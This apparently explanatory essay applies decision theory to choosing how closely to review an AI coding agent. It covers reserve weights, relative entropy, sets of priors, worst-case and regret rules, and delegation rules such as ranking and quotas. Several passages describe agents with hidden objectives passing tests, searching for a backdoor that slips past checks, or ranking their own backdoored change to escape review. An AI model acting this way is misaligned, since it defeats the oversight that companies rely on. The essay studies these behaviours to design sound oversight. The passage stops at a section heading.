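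Wald's theorem gives limited guidance because it permits any prior. In some problems it does not rule out any policy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policy maker whose data can bound a treatment's effect but not determine it exactly. Every decision rule is then undominated, however eccentric. An overseer whose tests cannot distinguish the hidden objective from the intended one is in a similar position and needs some further reason to prefer one policy to another.

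### Delegating to a capable but misaligned agent

An overseer can also use the averaging rule to decide whether to hand a decision to an AI. In a model of this choice that Herrmann and colleagues published in December 2025, a person is unsure about an agent's beliefs, its values and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to. The person delegates if doing so has the higher expected payoff, judged by the person's own values and probabilities.

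In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the three values. If Bob shared Alice's aims, he would leave her box shut after ruling out the 8, since the other two values average −1, and delegating to him would be worth 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is Alice's payoff plus 4 or minus 3, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it shut or leaves it shut when she would want it open. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, delegating to this Bob is worth 1.92. Alice should therefore decide for herself, because his misalignment lowers her average payoff by 0.42, which is more than the 0.33 his information adds.

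A second example shows the effect of reach alone, meaning the options a person has access to. Alice can choose among three boxes. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also choose two better boxes, whose contents average 2.5 and 5 and are never negative. Herrmann and colleagues score each person by the average loss from wrong decisions minus the average gain from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, so Alice does better by delegating, even if Bob charges her a fee, as long as it is smaller than the difference. She should delegate even to someone who wants to minimise her payoff if his worst option is better than her best. But greater reach can also make delegation worse, because an agent with access to more systems may also have more harmful options.

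The conditions are much stricter for someone who wants to delegate every possible decision. If the person and the agent have the same values, the person must totally trust the agent's beliefs. That means that on learning the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person must also expect it to be at least *t*. If their values may differ, the person must also agree with the agent's preferences between any two options after learning what the agent believes and values. This is close to perfect alignment. So a company could be right to let a coding agent fix bugs on its own, even if it shouldn't let the agent choose its own projects.

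This model has the same main weakness as the averaging rule, which is that the answer depends on the person's probabilities, and an objective given zero probability has no effect on it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn by trial and error whether an agent is worth delegating to, but note that this works less well as the stakes rise.

### Setting aside a reserve weight

An overseer who suspects that the list is incomplete can set aside a *reserve weight* ε for objectives that are missing from it, and assume that this weight falls wherever it would do the most damage. Each policy then scores

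(1 − ε) × (expected payoff over the listed objectives) + ε × (worst payoff)

Statisticians call this *contamination*. The overseer assumes that the right probabilities are a mixture (1 − ε)*p* + ε*q*, where *p* is the overseer's own distribution and *q* can be any distribution. The least favourable *q* puts all its weight on the policy's worst objective, which gives the formula above. Contamination is one version of the distributionally robust rule, with ε as the distance. It reduces to averaging when ε is zero and to the worst-case rule when ε is one.

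The overseer still has to write down a worst payoff for each policy. In the coding example these are −1,000, −50 and 10, all from the hidden column. But the company does not need to know what a hidden objective would be, only how bad the outcome could be under each level of review.

| Reserve weight | Light checks | Sampled review | Full review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | **93.6** | 78.4 | 20.0 |
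| 1% | **82.7** | 77.1 | 19.9 |
| 2% | 71.7 | **75.8** | 19.8 |
| 10% | −15.8 | **65.6** | 19.0 |
| 50% | −453.2 | 14.2 | **15.0** |

A short calculation gives the exact point at which the choice changes. Call the expected payoff that the overseer gives up by moving to a more cautious policy the *premium*, and the improvement in the worst payoff the *protection*. The cautious policy is better if

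ε × protection > (1 − ε) × premium

and the two policies are equally good when

ε = premium / (premium + protection)

Moving from light checks to sampled review has a premium of 93.6 − 78.4 = 15.2 and a protection of 1,000 − 50 = 950. The premium is lower than the 20 points that sampled review loses if the estimate is right, because it also includes the 8% chance that the agent is score-seeking. The break-even reserve weight is 15.2 / 965.2, or about 1.6%. Moving from sampled to full review has a premium of 58.4 and a protection of only 60, so it is worthwhile only if the reserve weight exceeds about 49%.

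Sampled review is therefore best over a very wide range of weights. It avoids nearly all of the disaster while giving up a modest amount of payoff, whereas full review gives up a lot to remove only the small harm that is left. This depends on the reviewers. If they were tired and sampled review had a worst payoff of −500, the first break-even weight would rise to about 3%.

For this table, contamination gives the same scores as Bayesian averaging over a longer list of objectives. All three policies do worst under the hidden objective, so a reserve weight of 2% is equivalent to adding that objective to the list with a probability of 2%. The methods differ when different policies do worst under different objectives. Suppose some agents would steal passwords from the engineers who read their work, so that full review also had a disastrous outcome. Under contamination, the overseer would score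 light checks with the whole reserve weight on the hidden objective, and full review with the whole reserve weight on password theft. No single distribution could put all of that weight on both, so contamination is then more cautious than averaging under any one set of probabilities.

### Relative entropy

Many economists and engineers measure errors in probabilities differently, using *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If *p* is the overseer's distribution and *q* is an alternative, the relative entropy is

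*R*(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*s*) log [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*s*)]

The relative entropy is zero when *q* and *p* are the same and grows as *q* moves weight to objectives that *p* makes unlikely. For example, if the agent is score-seeking with probability 8% under *p* and one-third under *q*, the relative entropy is ⅓ log 4.17 + ⅔ log 0.72, or about 0.26 with natural logarithms.

The overseer can follow the distributionally robust rule by setting a limit on relative entropy. For both light checks and sampled review, the worst distribution has the largest share of score-seeking agents that the limit allows. Light checks remain better until that share reaches one-third, so the overseer switches to sampled review once the limit exceeds 0.26.

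Hansen and Sargent developed a form of the rule that replaces the limit with a penalty. The overseer imagines an adversary who chooses *q* to lower the payoff but must pay λ for each unit of relative entropy. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give the resulting score for a policy:

min over *q* of { Σ *q*(*s*) *w*(*c*, *s*) + λ*R*(*q*‖*p*) } = −λ log Σ *p*(*s*) exp(−*w*(*c*, *s*)/λ)

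The right-hand side uses only the overseer's own probabilities, so it can be computed without searching through alternative distributions. The worst distribution multiplies each objective's probability by exp(−*w*/λ) and rescales, so worse outcomes get exponentially more weight. A high λ heavily penalizes the adversary for departing from the overseer's probabilities, which brings the overseer close to plain averaging. A low λ suits an overseer who is more worried that those probabilities are wrong.

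With λ = 50, light checks score 86.3 and sampled review scores 78.1. The worst distribution for light checks then raises the chance of a score-seeking agent from 8% to 30%. With λ = 20, light checks score 66.7 and sampled review scores 77.4. Sampled review scores higher once λ falls just below 30. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains that the λ in the penalty can also serve as the multiplier on the limit, and that the penalty and limit forms lead to the same observed behaviour even though they can rank some plans differently.

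An overseer may doubt both how probable each objective is and what an agent with that objective would do. The company might be wrong that 8% of agents are score-seeking, and also wrong that sampled review is worth 60 points with such an agent. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes how Hansen and Sargent gave each kind of doubt its own penalty in a 2007 model of hidden states. It also shows that the two penalties combine into a single relative entropy only when they are equally strong.

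### Why relative entropy cannot protect against a zero

The hidden objective does not affect any of these relative-entropy scores, because *p* gives it a probability of zero. Any *q* that gives it a positive probability has infinite relative entropy, since the calculation divides by zero, so the adversary can never choose such a *q*. In the formula on the right-hand side, the hidden objective contributes 0 × exp(1,000/λ), which is zero for every λ. Changing the payoff of light checks under that objective from −1,000 to −1,000,000 would not alter the score. An overseer using this rule would also never choose full review, because sampled review beats it under both of the remaining objectives.

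Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe a decision maker who has several well-motivated models, fears that none of them is correct, and surrounds them with a "protective belt" of other models. With relative entropy, however, the belt contains only new probabilities for events that at least one of the original models already allows. Accordingly, one of their axioms requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two options that are certain to turn out the same under every original model. A company that followed this rule would still see no reason to install the free off switch.

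The company can fix this by adding the hidden objective to the list with a small probability, but the result is very sensitive to that probability. With λ = 100 and no weight on the hidden objective, light checks score 90.6. If the company gives it a probability of one in a thousand and scales down the others to fit, its probability rises to 98% under the worst distribution and the score for light checks falls to −311. Plain averaging with the same one in a thousand would still favour light checks, by 92.5 to 78.3. Relative entropy works well for an overseer who may have misjudged the odds between known objectives, but when objectives may be missing, contamination is simpler and its assumption is easier to see.

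### Using a set of priors

Relative entropy and contamination both start from one distribution and allow for errors around it. An overseer who cannot settle on one distribution can instead name a set of plausible priors, Γ, and choose the policy whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest. Statisticians call this *gamma-minimax*, which *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces to Herbert Robbins in 1951. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows how it connects averaging with the worst-case rule. The overseer is averaging if Γ contains one prior and following the worst-case rule if Γ contains every possible prior.

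Suppose the company thinks the hidden objective has a probability somewhere between 0 and 5%, with the probabilities of the other two objectives in their usual ratio. Every policy scores lowest when the hidden objective's probability is 5%. At that probability, light checks score 38.9, sampled review 72.0 and full review 19.5, so the company chooses sampled review.

This overseer breaks the independence condition, and Hansen and Sargent explain how Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defended doing so in 1989. Suppose one policy yields 100 under objective A and nothing under objective B, and another yields the reverse. An overseer with no idea which objective is true might be indifferent between them. A coin toss between the two policies has an expected payoff of 50 whichever objective is true, so the overseer knows the odds. Independence requires the overseer to be indifferent between the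 coin toss and either policy. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker conditions let the overseer prefer the coin toss, and they showed that someone who meets these conditions acts on the least favourable of a set of priors.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out a drawback of this freedom. The best plan before seeing the data may differ from the best action afterwards, which cannot happen to someone who averages with one prior. Suppose an agent has passed every test, so that it must have either the intended objective or the hidden one, and the company has no idea which. The largest regret is 60 for sampled review and 80 for full review. If the company rolls a die and chooses sampled review on four of the numbers and full review on the other two, its expected regret is 40 under either objective, which is the best it can do. But if the die comes up for full review, the company faces a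 largest regret of 80 if it follows the plan and 60 if it switches to sampled review, so it wants to switch. Test results that carry no information about the objective can have the same effect as the die.

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) likewise stresses that a set of priors does not single out one best rule. The overseer must also decide whether to prepare for the worst prior before or after the data arrive. Preparing beforehand, which most statisticians call "gamma-minimax", can require a rule that is hard to compute. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) used a standard learning algorithm to approximate such a rule for a treatment choice. The approximate rule had a worst-case loss of 0.9377, compared with 0.9375 for the exact solution.

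### What data can settle and what they cannot

The most useful sets of priors for oversight separate what tests can reveal from what they cannot. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) worked out this kind of Bayes-robust rule in detail in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. They use *P* for the part that data can settle and θ for the part that matters for the payoff. Knowing *P* exactly would narrow θ to a range but not settle it. Their decision maker proceeds in three steps.

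1. For each possible value of *P*, find the largest loss or regret that each action could have, over all the values of θ that *P* allows.
2. Average these worst cases over the probabilities for *P*, given the data.
3. Choose the action with the smallest average.

They trace this mixture of averaging and worst-case reasoning to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. A practical advantage over full averaging is that the answer doesn't depend on the overseer's prior for θ within its range. The prior for *P* matters less as data accumulate, but the data never revise the prior for θ within that range, so a Bayesian's answer would always depend on it.

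Suppose the company's tests can tell whether a coding agent cuts corners, but a clean agent could have either the intended or the hidden objective. If 8% of agents cut corners and the company doesn't know how the other 92% divide between the two objectives, the average worst payoffs are −918 for light checks, −41 for sampled review and 10.8 for full review, so the company would choose full review. If it could argue that at most 5% of the clean agents have the hidden objective, the payoffs would be 43.0, 72.4 and 19.5, and it would choose sampled review. It would choose light checks only if it could lower that bound below about 1.7%. Under this rule, an argument that limits the share of hidden objectives can help more than any number of extra tests for corner-cutting.

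With no bound on the hidden share, using regret instead of payoff changes the selected policy from full review to sampled review. The average largest regrets are 932 for light checks, 55 for sampled review and 77 for full review. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) favours regret in a similar setting because the loss can include a constant that no policy affects but that can still change which policy looks safest. In the coding example, even the best policy has a payoff of only 10 under the hidden objective, and regret subtracts this unavoidable shortfall. The paper also shows that a form of certainty equivalence holds for the regret version but not the loss version.

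### Why plugging in an estimate falls short

An overseer could try to keep the best-estimate rule by estimating *P*, treating the estimate as exact and guarding only against the worst case for θ. Christensen and colleagues prove that this plug-in approach can be worse than theirs even in large samples. They judge an approach by its average excess loss, compared with someone who knew *P*, across values of *P* so close together that the data can barely distinguish them. The problem arises when the worst-case loss has a kink, a point where its slope changes abruptly. In linear control, small errors add little loss because the loss is nearly flat in the region around them, but there is no such flat region around a kink.

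Their main example is whether to offer job training to young people in Germany in 2010. The planner has 14 randomised trials from various countries, covering groups of different ages and sexes in different economic conditions. Each trial sets a lower and an upper limit on how good the programme could be in Germany, and the limits are looser for trials whose participants and economies were less similar to the German case. The planner takes the highest lower limit, *L*, and the lowest upper limit, *U*. If zero lies between them, the largest regret is −*L* from offering the training and *U* from withholding it, so the planner should offer it if *L* + *U* is at least zero.

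For young men, two trials nearly tied for the highest lower limit, with −0.3190 from a trial in the United States and −0.3298 from one in Brazil. The average standard error across the trials was 0.034, so the data could not show which limit was higher. A plug-in planner uses −0.3190. But the larger of two uncertain numbers is, on average, higher than the larger of their estimates, because either number might turn out to be high. If each limit had a standard error of 0.034, the larger one would average about −0.305. This small difference changed the decision. A planner would reject the training under the plug-in rule but choose it under the rule of Christensen and colleagues. For young women, the trials that set the limits were further apart, and a planner would choose the training under either rule.

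Accounting for uncertainty made the planner bolder in this case. A similar kink would appear if a company used the tightest of several auditors' limits on the chance of a hidden objective.

### Is the size of the set arbitrary?

The main objection to these rules is that the overseer has to choose ε, λ or Γ, and the choice can decide the outcome. A company that wants light checks can set the reserve weight at 1%, a regulator that wants full review can set it at 50%, and neither has data to prove the other wrong.

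One reply is that the overseer rarely needs an exact reserve weight. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014), a study of how to set limits on exposure to hazards, mixed a second prior into its main one and tracked how the recommended limit changed as the second prior's weight rose from 0 to 1. A company can do the same with its reserve weight. Its choice of oversight would change at 1.6% and 49%, so people who disagree about whether the right weight is 5% or 30% would still agree on sampled review. An overseer who uses the best-estimate or averaging rule has also chosen a reserve weight, of zero, which is reasonable only for someone certain that the list is complete.

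Critics can answer that the arbitrariness has moved to the payoffs. If the worst outcome of light checks were −100, the first break-even weight would be 23%. At −10,000 it would be 0.15%, and at −1,000,000 about 0.0015%. Anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster can justify abandoning light checks on the slightest suspicion. This is a real weakness, so the overseer has to defend a limit on the damage as carefully as the reserve weight. The averaging rule has the same problem once its list of objectives includes the hidden one.

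Data can sometimes determine the size of the set. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent decide how much error to guard against by asking how large an error could have gone unnoticed in the decision maker's past records. Relative entropy suits this because it is the average evidence that each observation provides against a wrong distribution. Suppose the company has learned the true objectives of 20 similar agents. If one-third of such agents were really score-seeking, those records would on average provide 20 × 0.26 = 5.2 units of evidence against the figure of 8%, or odds of about 180 to 1. The company would probably have noticed an error that large, so it need not guard against it. The overseer can also rule out some errors directly. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) notes that a relative-entropy penalty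 treats all kinds of error alike, and combines it with a hard limit that excludes errors the decision maker considers impossible.

This method cannot set the reserve weight, because an agent with a hidden objective can leave the same clean record as one with the intended objective. The overseer has to rely on judgement, but a rough one can be enough. Kokotajlo's three forecasters gave 50%, 90% and 50% to "other goals". If the overseer used these figures directly as reserve weights, full review would be the best choice on all three forecasts. But that assumes every unlisted goal is as harmful as the hidden objective, which is very pessimistic. If only some share of them were that harmful and the rest resembled the listed objectives, sampled review would be the best choice on all three forecasts for any share between about 3% and 55%.

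## Guarding against the worst payoff or the worst regret

An overseer who cannot defend any probabilities, or even a range of them, can still compare policies one objective at a time, using either the worst-case rule or the regret rule. Abraham Wald studied the worst-case rule in his work on statistical decisions, and Leonard Savage proposed the regret rule in 1951. The two rules lead to different policies for the coding agent.

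### How the list decides the worst case

In the notation used earlier, the worst-case rule is:

choose *c* to maximise [smallest *w*(*c*, *s*) over all objectives *s* on the list]

Across all three objectives, the lowest payoffs are −1,000 for light checks, −50 for sampled review and 10 for full review, so the company chooses full review. If the company lists only the two objectives it recognised, the lowest payoffs are 20, 60 and 20, and it chooses sampled review, even though the agent and the evidence about the agent are the same.

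A longer list can also lead to less review. Suppose the company adds the objective of stealing reviewers' passwords, with payoffs of −20, −60 and −200. Full review now has a worse outcome than sampled review, so the company switches back to sampled review.

| Objectives on the list | Light checks | Sampled review | Full review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intended, score-seeking | 20 | **60** | 20 |
| Intended, score-seeking, hidden | −1,000 | −50 | **10** |
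| Intended, score-seeking, hidden, password theft | −1,000 | **−60** | −200 |

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, calls the rule "intentionally ultra-conservative". But it is conservative only about the objectives someone listed, and a single far-fetched entry can change the decision. A reserve weight is a middle course that gives a suspected objective a little influence without letting it determine the whole decision.

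### Reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that they have several reasons for this and often confuse them.

The most direct reason to guard against the worst case is that the agent may be a real adversary. Suppose an agent knows a hundred ways to hide a backdoor in a program, and the company's checks catch 99 of them. If the agent picked one at random, it would get a backdoor through 1% of the time. But an agent that wants to succeed will look for the one that works, and if it can find it, the checks achieve almost nothing. Even if very few of the possible actions are disastrous, the company isn't safe, because the agent is searching for those actions.

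Another reason to plan for the worst case is generality. A cryptographer designing a private messaging system assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. The cryptographer knows this is usually false, but a system that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, a review process that would contain an agent with the hidden objective would also be safe for agents with better ones, so the company would not need to find out which kind it had. But such a process may not exist, or may sacrifice most of the agent's usefulness.

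Researchers also assume the worst because it makes the analysis easier. They can study one simple, pessimistic case instead of describing a range of cases and their probabilities. In computer science, worst-case proofs often come well before average-case proofs. But the simplification can go too far. No learning method does well in every conceivable environment, so a researcher has to choose which part of the problem to treat pessimistically. The best available policy for the worst case may also still be unacceptable.

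*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives further reasons that concern where to spend effort. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely may still work on the unlikely bad scenarios, because extra work makes the most difference where the outcome is in doubt. The essay credits the researcher Mary Phuong with separating such reasons from reasons to expect a bad outcome. A company deciding how closely to review an agent needs the second kind, since a scenario that is a good research problem isn't necessarily a good basis for policy.

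However, many small dangers can add up. The essay imagines about a hundred scenarios, each as implausible as a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data. With even 20 independent scenarios, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 2%. If each were as harmful as the hidden objective, that would exceed the break-even reserve weight of 1.6% and move the company from light checks to sampled review.

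### Why it matters how common a bad objective is

The argument from a real adversary applies to an agent that already has a bad objective, but not to the process that produced the agent, because the training algorithm is not trying to harm anyone. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that if training could produce some models with a hidden objective, what matters is how common such models are, not whether they exist. If half of the models that training might produce were aligned, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

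This suggests assuming the worst within each column of the payoff table and using probabilities across the columns. The −1,000 for light checks should describe the most damaging thing an agent with the hidden objective could do under light checks, not the average of everything it might do. The company should then weight that figure by the chance that its agent has the hidden objective. If the chance is one in a thousand, light checks are still the best policy on average, but if it is one in twenty, sampled review is better. The worst-case rule selects full review in both cases.

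The best policy depends on the share of deployed agents that have the hidden objective, which may be higher than their share of all the agents a company trains. Suppose that 1% of trained agents have the hidden objective and that half of all trained agents fail the company's checks. If every agent with the hidden objective behaves well enough to pass, these agents make up 2% of those that remain. The checks have removed many bad agents but doubled the share of the most dangerous ones, which is now too high for light checks to be the best policy.

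### A delegation rule for a whole class of objectives

The worst-case rule can be useful even if nobody knows the AI's objective, as long as the overseer knows something about the class of objectives it belongs to. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies a principal who hands many decisions to an agent with unknown preferences. For example, a school lets a teacher grade a class. The teacher knows how well each student did, but may be too generous or too harsh, or may give too many As and Fs. The school does not know which of these biases the teacher has, and wants a grading rule that works for every kind of teacher it might have.

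The same problem arises if a company lets an AI decide how much human review to give each code change written by other programmers. Each change needs between 0 and 12 hours of review, with every value equally likely. The AI can see how many hours a change needs, but the company cannot. The company's loss for each change is the square of the difference between the hours of review it gets and the hours it needs.

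Frankel's principal knows how the needs are distributed and averages over them. The worst case covers only the agent's preferences. The main class of preferences has a property called *increasing differences*. If *U*(*a*, *t*) is the agent's payoff from giving *a* hours to a change that needs *t* hours, then for any *a*₂ > *a*₁ and *t*₂ > *t*₁,

*U*(*a*₂, *t*₂) − *U*(*a*₁, *t*₂) ≥ *U*(*a*₂, *t*₁) − *U*(*a*₁, *t*₁)

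An AI in this class gains at least as much from extra review of a change that needs more review as from extra review of one that needs less. It may want far too little or far too much review overall, as long as it agrees with the company about which changes should get more.

For such an agent, the company can use a *ranking* rule. The company fixes the amounts of review in advance, say 4 hours for one change and 8 for another, and asks the AI only which change needs more. The argument that every agent in the class will answer honestly has three steps.

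1. The company has fixed the amounts, so the AI cannot raise or lower the total. It can only decide which change gets which amount.
2. Suppose the AI gives 8 hours to the safer change and 4 to the riskier one. Swapping them changes its payoff by *U*(4, safer) + *U*(8, riskier) − *U*(8, safer) − *U*(4, riskier). By the condition above, this is never negative.
3. The same is true of the company's own payoff. The AI therefore does what the company would have done if it could see how much review each change needed.

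Frankel calls this *aligned delegation* because every type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. Suppose the two changes need 3 and 10 hours. The table gives the sum of squared errors as the company and three AIs would each measure it.

| Who is judging | Hours wanted | Loss if the riskier change gets 8 | Loss if the riskier change gets 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company | 3 and 10 | **5** | 61 |
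| AI that wants half as much review | 1.5 and 5 | **15.25** | 43.25 |
| AI that wants five extra hours | 8 and 15 | **65** | 121 |
| AI that wants risky changes to escape review | 9 and 2 | 61 | **5** |

The first two AIs disagree with the company about the right amount of review but still make the same choice. The last AI, which is outside the class, does the opposite.

### Why more flexibility would not help

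Giving the AI more freedom would help the company if the AI were friendly, but Frankel proved that no rule guarantees a better result across the whole class than the best ranking rule. The class includes extreme agents, such as one that cares almost entirely about making the average amount of review as low as possible. If the company offers any choice over the average, this agent will always pick the lowest, whatever the changes need. It may then care about making the amounts as equal or as unequal as possible, and will use any remaining freedom to do so. The amounts therefore end up the same for every batch of changes, and the agent uses what it knows only to decide which change gets which amount. The company could have fixed the amounts itself and chosen better ones.

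The best amounts for two changes are 4 and 8 hours, the average needs of the safer and riskier of the two. This is one of Frankel's examples, rescaled from 0–1 to 0–12. Without input from the AI, the company would give each change 6 hours, and the expected squared error would be 12 per change. If the AI ranks the two changes, the error falls to 8. With three changes, the best amounts are 3, 6 and 9 hours and the error is 6. With 99 changes, the error is 0.24, because the company can closely estimate how much review a change needs from its place in a long ranking.

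Ranking requires the AI to see all the changes first. If they arrive one at a time, the company can instead use a *quota*, a list of amounts that the AI must use once each. For two changes, the best quota is 4.5 and 7.5 hours. The AI gives the first change 4.5 hours if that change needs less than 6 hours, the average need of the second change.

Quotas work for a smaller class of preferences. Two AIs can rank any two changes they have both seen the same way and still disagree on whether a moderately risky change is worse than an unknown one. Frankel therefore requires agents who judge an uncertain change by its average need, as agents with a family of squared-loss preferences do.

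If the principal knows more about the agent, a looser rule is safe. Suppose the AI wants the company's ideal amount plus some unknown constant λ, the same for every change. Its payoff is −(*a* − *t* − λ)², which expands to

−(*a* − *t*)² + 2λ*a* + terms that do not depend on *a*

The first term is the company's own payoff. The second adds up to 2λ times the total hours, so if the company fixes the total, λ has no effect on the AI's choice. The company can give the AI a *budget* of 12 hours for two changes and let it divide them freely. For changes that need 3 and 10 hours, the AI that wants five extra hours on each would choose 2.5 and 9.5, the same division the company would choose.

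| Rule for two changes | Expected error if the AI sees both first | Expected error if they arrive one at a time |
|---|---:|---:|
| No input from the AI | 12 | 12 |
| Ranking or quota | 8 | 9.75 |
| Budget of 12 hours | 6 | 9 |

The budget does better than ranking only if the company is right about the kind of bias. The AI that wants half as much review would divide the 12 hours into 4.25 and 7.75, because it sees less difference between the two changes than the company does. The company's loss would then be 6.6, compared with 0.5 for an AI with a constant bias and 5 under the ranking rule. Frankel shows that the company could deal with this AI too by fixing both the average and the variance of the amounts.

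### Objectives outside the class

An AI that wants risky changes to escape review would reverse the ranking. The expected error would then be 24 per change, twice what it would be if the company had never asked. The hidden objective in the coding example could easily be of this kind. An AI that had agreed to protect a particular backdoor is also outside the class, because Frankel's agents care about what a change needs and how much review it gets, not about which change it is. With 99 changes to rank, the AI could put the backdoor at the bottom, where it would get about seven minutes of review.

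Whether a score-seeking AI falls inside the class depends on whose work it is ranking. If other programmers wrote the changes, it may have no reason to protect the bad ones. But if it wrote them itself and wants them to pass, it would rather reviewers spent their time on its good work. The model also assumes that the agent has no control over how much review the changes need, which is false if the AI can choose how carefully to write them.

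Some agents in the class care only about how much review takes place, not where it goes, so they are indifferent between an honest ranking and a random one. Frankel assumes that indifferent agents do what the principal prefers, but a real AI might not.

The company can therefore use ranking, quotas and budgets to handle an AI that is lazy, over-cautious or keen to save money, without finding out which it is. It still has to determine whether the AI is a saboteur before relying on any of these rules. The guarantee depends on the class of objectives, just as the worst-case rule depends on the list.

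### When restrictions make an agent harder to predict

*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) shows that not knowing an agent's preferences can be a reason to give it more freedom, although it may seem a reason to give it less. In the paper's model, the principal knows what the agent would do if it were free, but can't predict what it would choose instead if a restriction ruled out its favourite action.

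Suppose an AI adjusts two settings on a company's servers, and the company always wants them moved in the same direction as the AI would move them, but only 60% as far. Today the AI would move the first setting by 1 and leave the second alone, while the company would prefer to move the first by 0.6. If the AI is free to act, it misses the company's ideal by 0.4, for a squared error of 0.16.

The company could instead forbid any move longer than 0.6, measured across both settings. If the AI always took the nearest permitted move, it would move the first setting by 0.6 and the error would be zero. But an AI that cares more about some kinds of deviation than others might move the first setting by 0.36 and the second by 0.48. That move is also 0.6 long, and it is nearly the best one allowed under some plausible set of preferences. The squared error would be 0.288, which is worse than with no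 limit but better than the 0.36 that would result from forbidding all movement.

Alonso and colleagues solved a general version of this example, in which the agent's ideal move can be anywhere in a disk of radius 1 and the principal wants a fixed fraction λ of that move. If the principal knows how the agent makes trade-offs, the best rule is always a limit between no freedom and full freedom. If it doesn't know, the rule that does best in the worst case is full freedom when λ is above one half and no freedom when λ is below it. With λ at 0.6, for example, the principal permits moves of length 1 even though it would never want one longer than 0.6.

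The case for giving the agent freedom is stronger if the agent and the principal agree about most things. In another example, the agent makes many choices at once, and the principal disagrees with only some of them. Restricting the disputed choices could lead the agent to distort the agreed ones. With squared losses, full freedom is the best rule once there are enough agreed choices for each disputed one. The proof requires more than 12 agreed choices per disputed choice, and considerably more if some situations are rare.

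These results depend on knowing what the agent would do if unrestricted, or at least a set of things it might do. An overseer who fears the hidden objective does not know this, or knows only that the agent's choice could be disastrous. The argument for more freedom applies to an AI with a familiar and modest bias, and it is mainly a reason to avoid elaborate restrictions whose side effects nobody has thought through. Alonso and colleagues also prove that the permitted set should have no gaps, which for a single setting means one unbroken range.

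An overseer who wants a robust rule must choose which unknown to guard against, because the advice changes if the uncertainty is about the situations the agent will face instead of the agent's preferences. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that the permitted set should sometimes have a gap just above a sensible default, because permitting those actions would tempt an agent with an upward bias away from the default. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that the best protection against an unknown distribution of situations can involve lotteries. The agent gets its own ideal action in some situations, and in others the rule selects an action at random, with odds that depend on the agent's report.

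### The regret rule

Regret leaves out any loss that no policy could have avoided. In the same notation, the regret rule is:

choose *c* to minimise [largest regret(*c*, *s*) over all objectives *s* on the list]

| Oversight policy | Regret if intended | Regret if score-seeking | Regret if hidden | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light checks | 0 | 40 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Sampled review | 20 | 0 | 60 | **60** |
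| Full review | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Under the regret rule, the company chooses sampled review. The worst-case rule led to full review because it used only the hidden column, where full review is 60 points better than sampled review. The regret rule also includes the 80 points that full review loses if the agent has the intended objective. If the company removes the hidden objective from the list, the largest regrets are 40, 20 and 80, and it still chooses sampled review. In this example, at least, the choice depends less on which objectives are listed than it does under the worst-case rule.

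Manski points out that an overseer who keeps the largest regret small will do nearly as well as possible whatever the truth is. This is often a realistic aim when nobody can guarantee a good result in absolute terms.

A limit on regret can also determine how much testing is enough. Manski describes a trial that compared surgery with observation for patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. Its designers wanted to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in survival and accepted a 17% chance of missing one, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. Manski and a co-author calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret that low, after allowing for the side effects of surgery, but the trial enrolled 1,939. A company could similarly decide how many of an agent's changes to inspect by setting a limit on regret, provided the agent behaves the same way during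 the inspection as afterwards.

### Mixing two policies

The die described earlier, which selects sampled review two-thirds of the time and full review otherwise, lowers the company's largest expected regret to 40. If the probability of sampled review is *p*, the expected regret is 80 − 60*p* under the intended objective and 60*p* under the hidden one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 2/3. At this probability, the expected regret is only about 13 if the agent is score-seeking.

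Instead of rolling a die, a company with many copies of the agent could put two-thirds of them under sampled review and the rest under full review. If all the copies have the same objective, the average regret per agent is guaranteed to be at most 40. Mixing does not help a company that follows the worst-case rule, because any share of sampled review would lower the payoff under the hidden objective below 10.

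Without mixing, the company chooses sampled review by only a narrow margin. The largest regret from sampled review is 60 points, the difference between payoffs of 10 and −50. If its payoff under the hidden objective fell below −70, that regret would exceed 80 and the company would switch to full review. Slightly more tired reviewers could lower the payoff that far. With mixing, the company would shift gradually towards full review. At a payoff of −90, it would divide the agents equally between the two policies and its largest regret would be 50.

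The size of the disaster under light checks hardly matters to this choice. Whether the payoff is −1,000 or −1,000,000, light checks have by far the largest regret, and the company chooses between the other two policies. Someone who wants full review therefore has to argue that sampled review would let through more harm than the company thinks, rather than that light checks could lead to a bigger disaster.

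### How an unused option can change the choice

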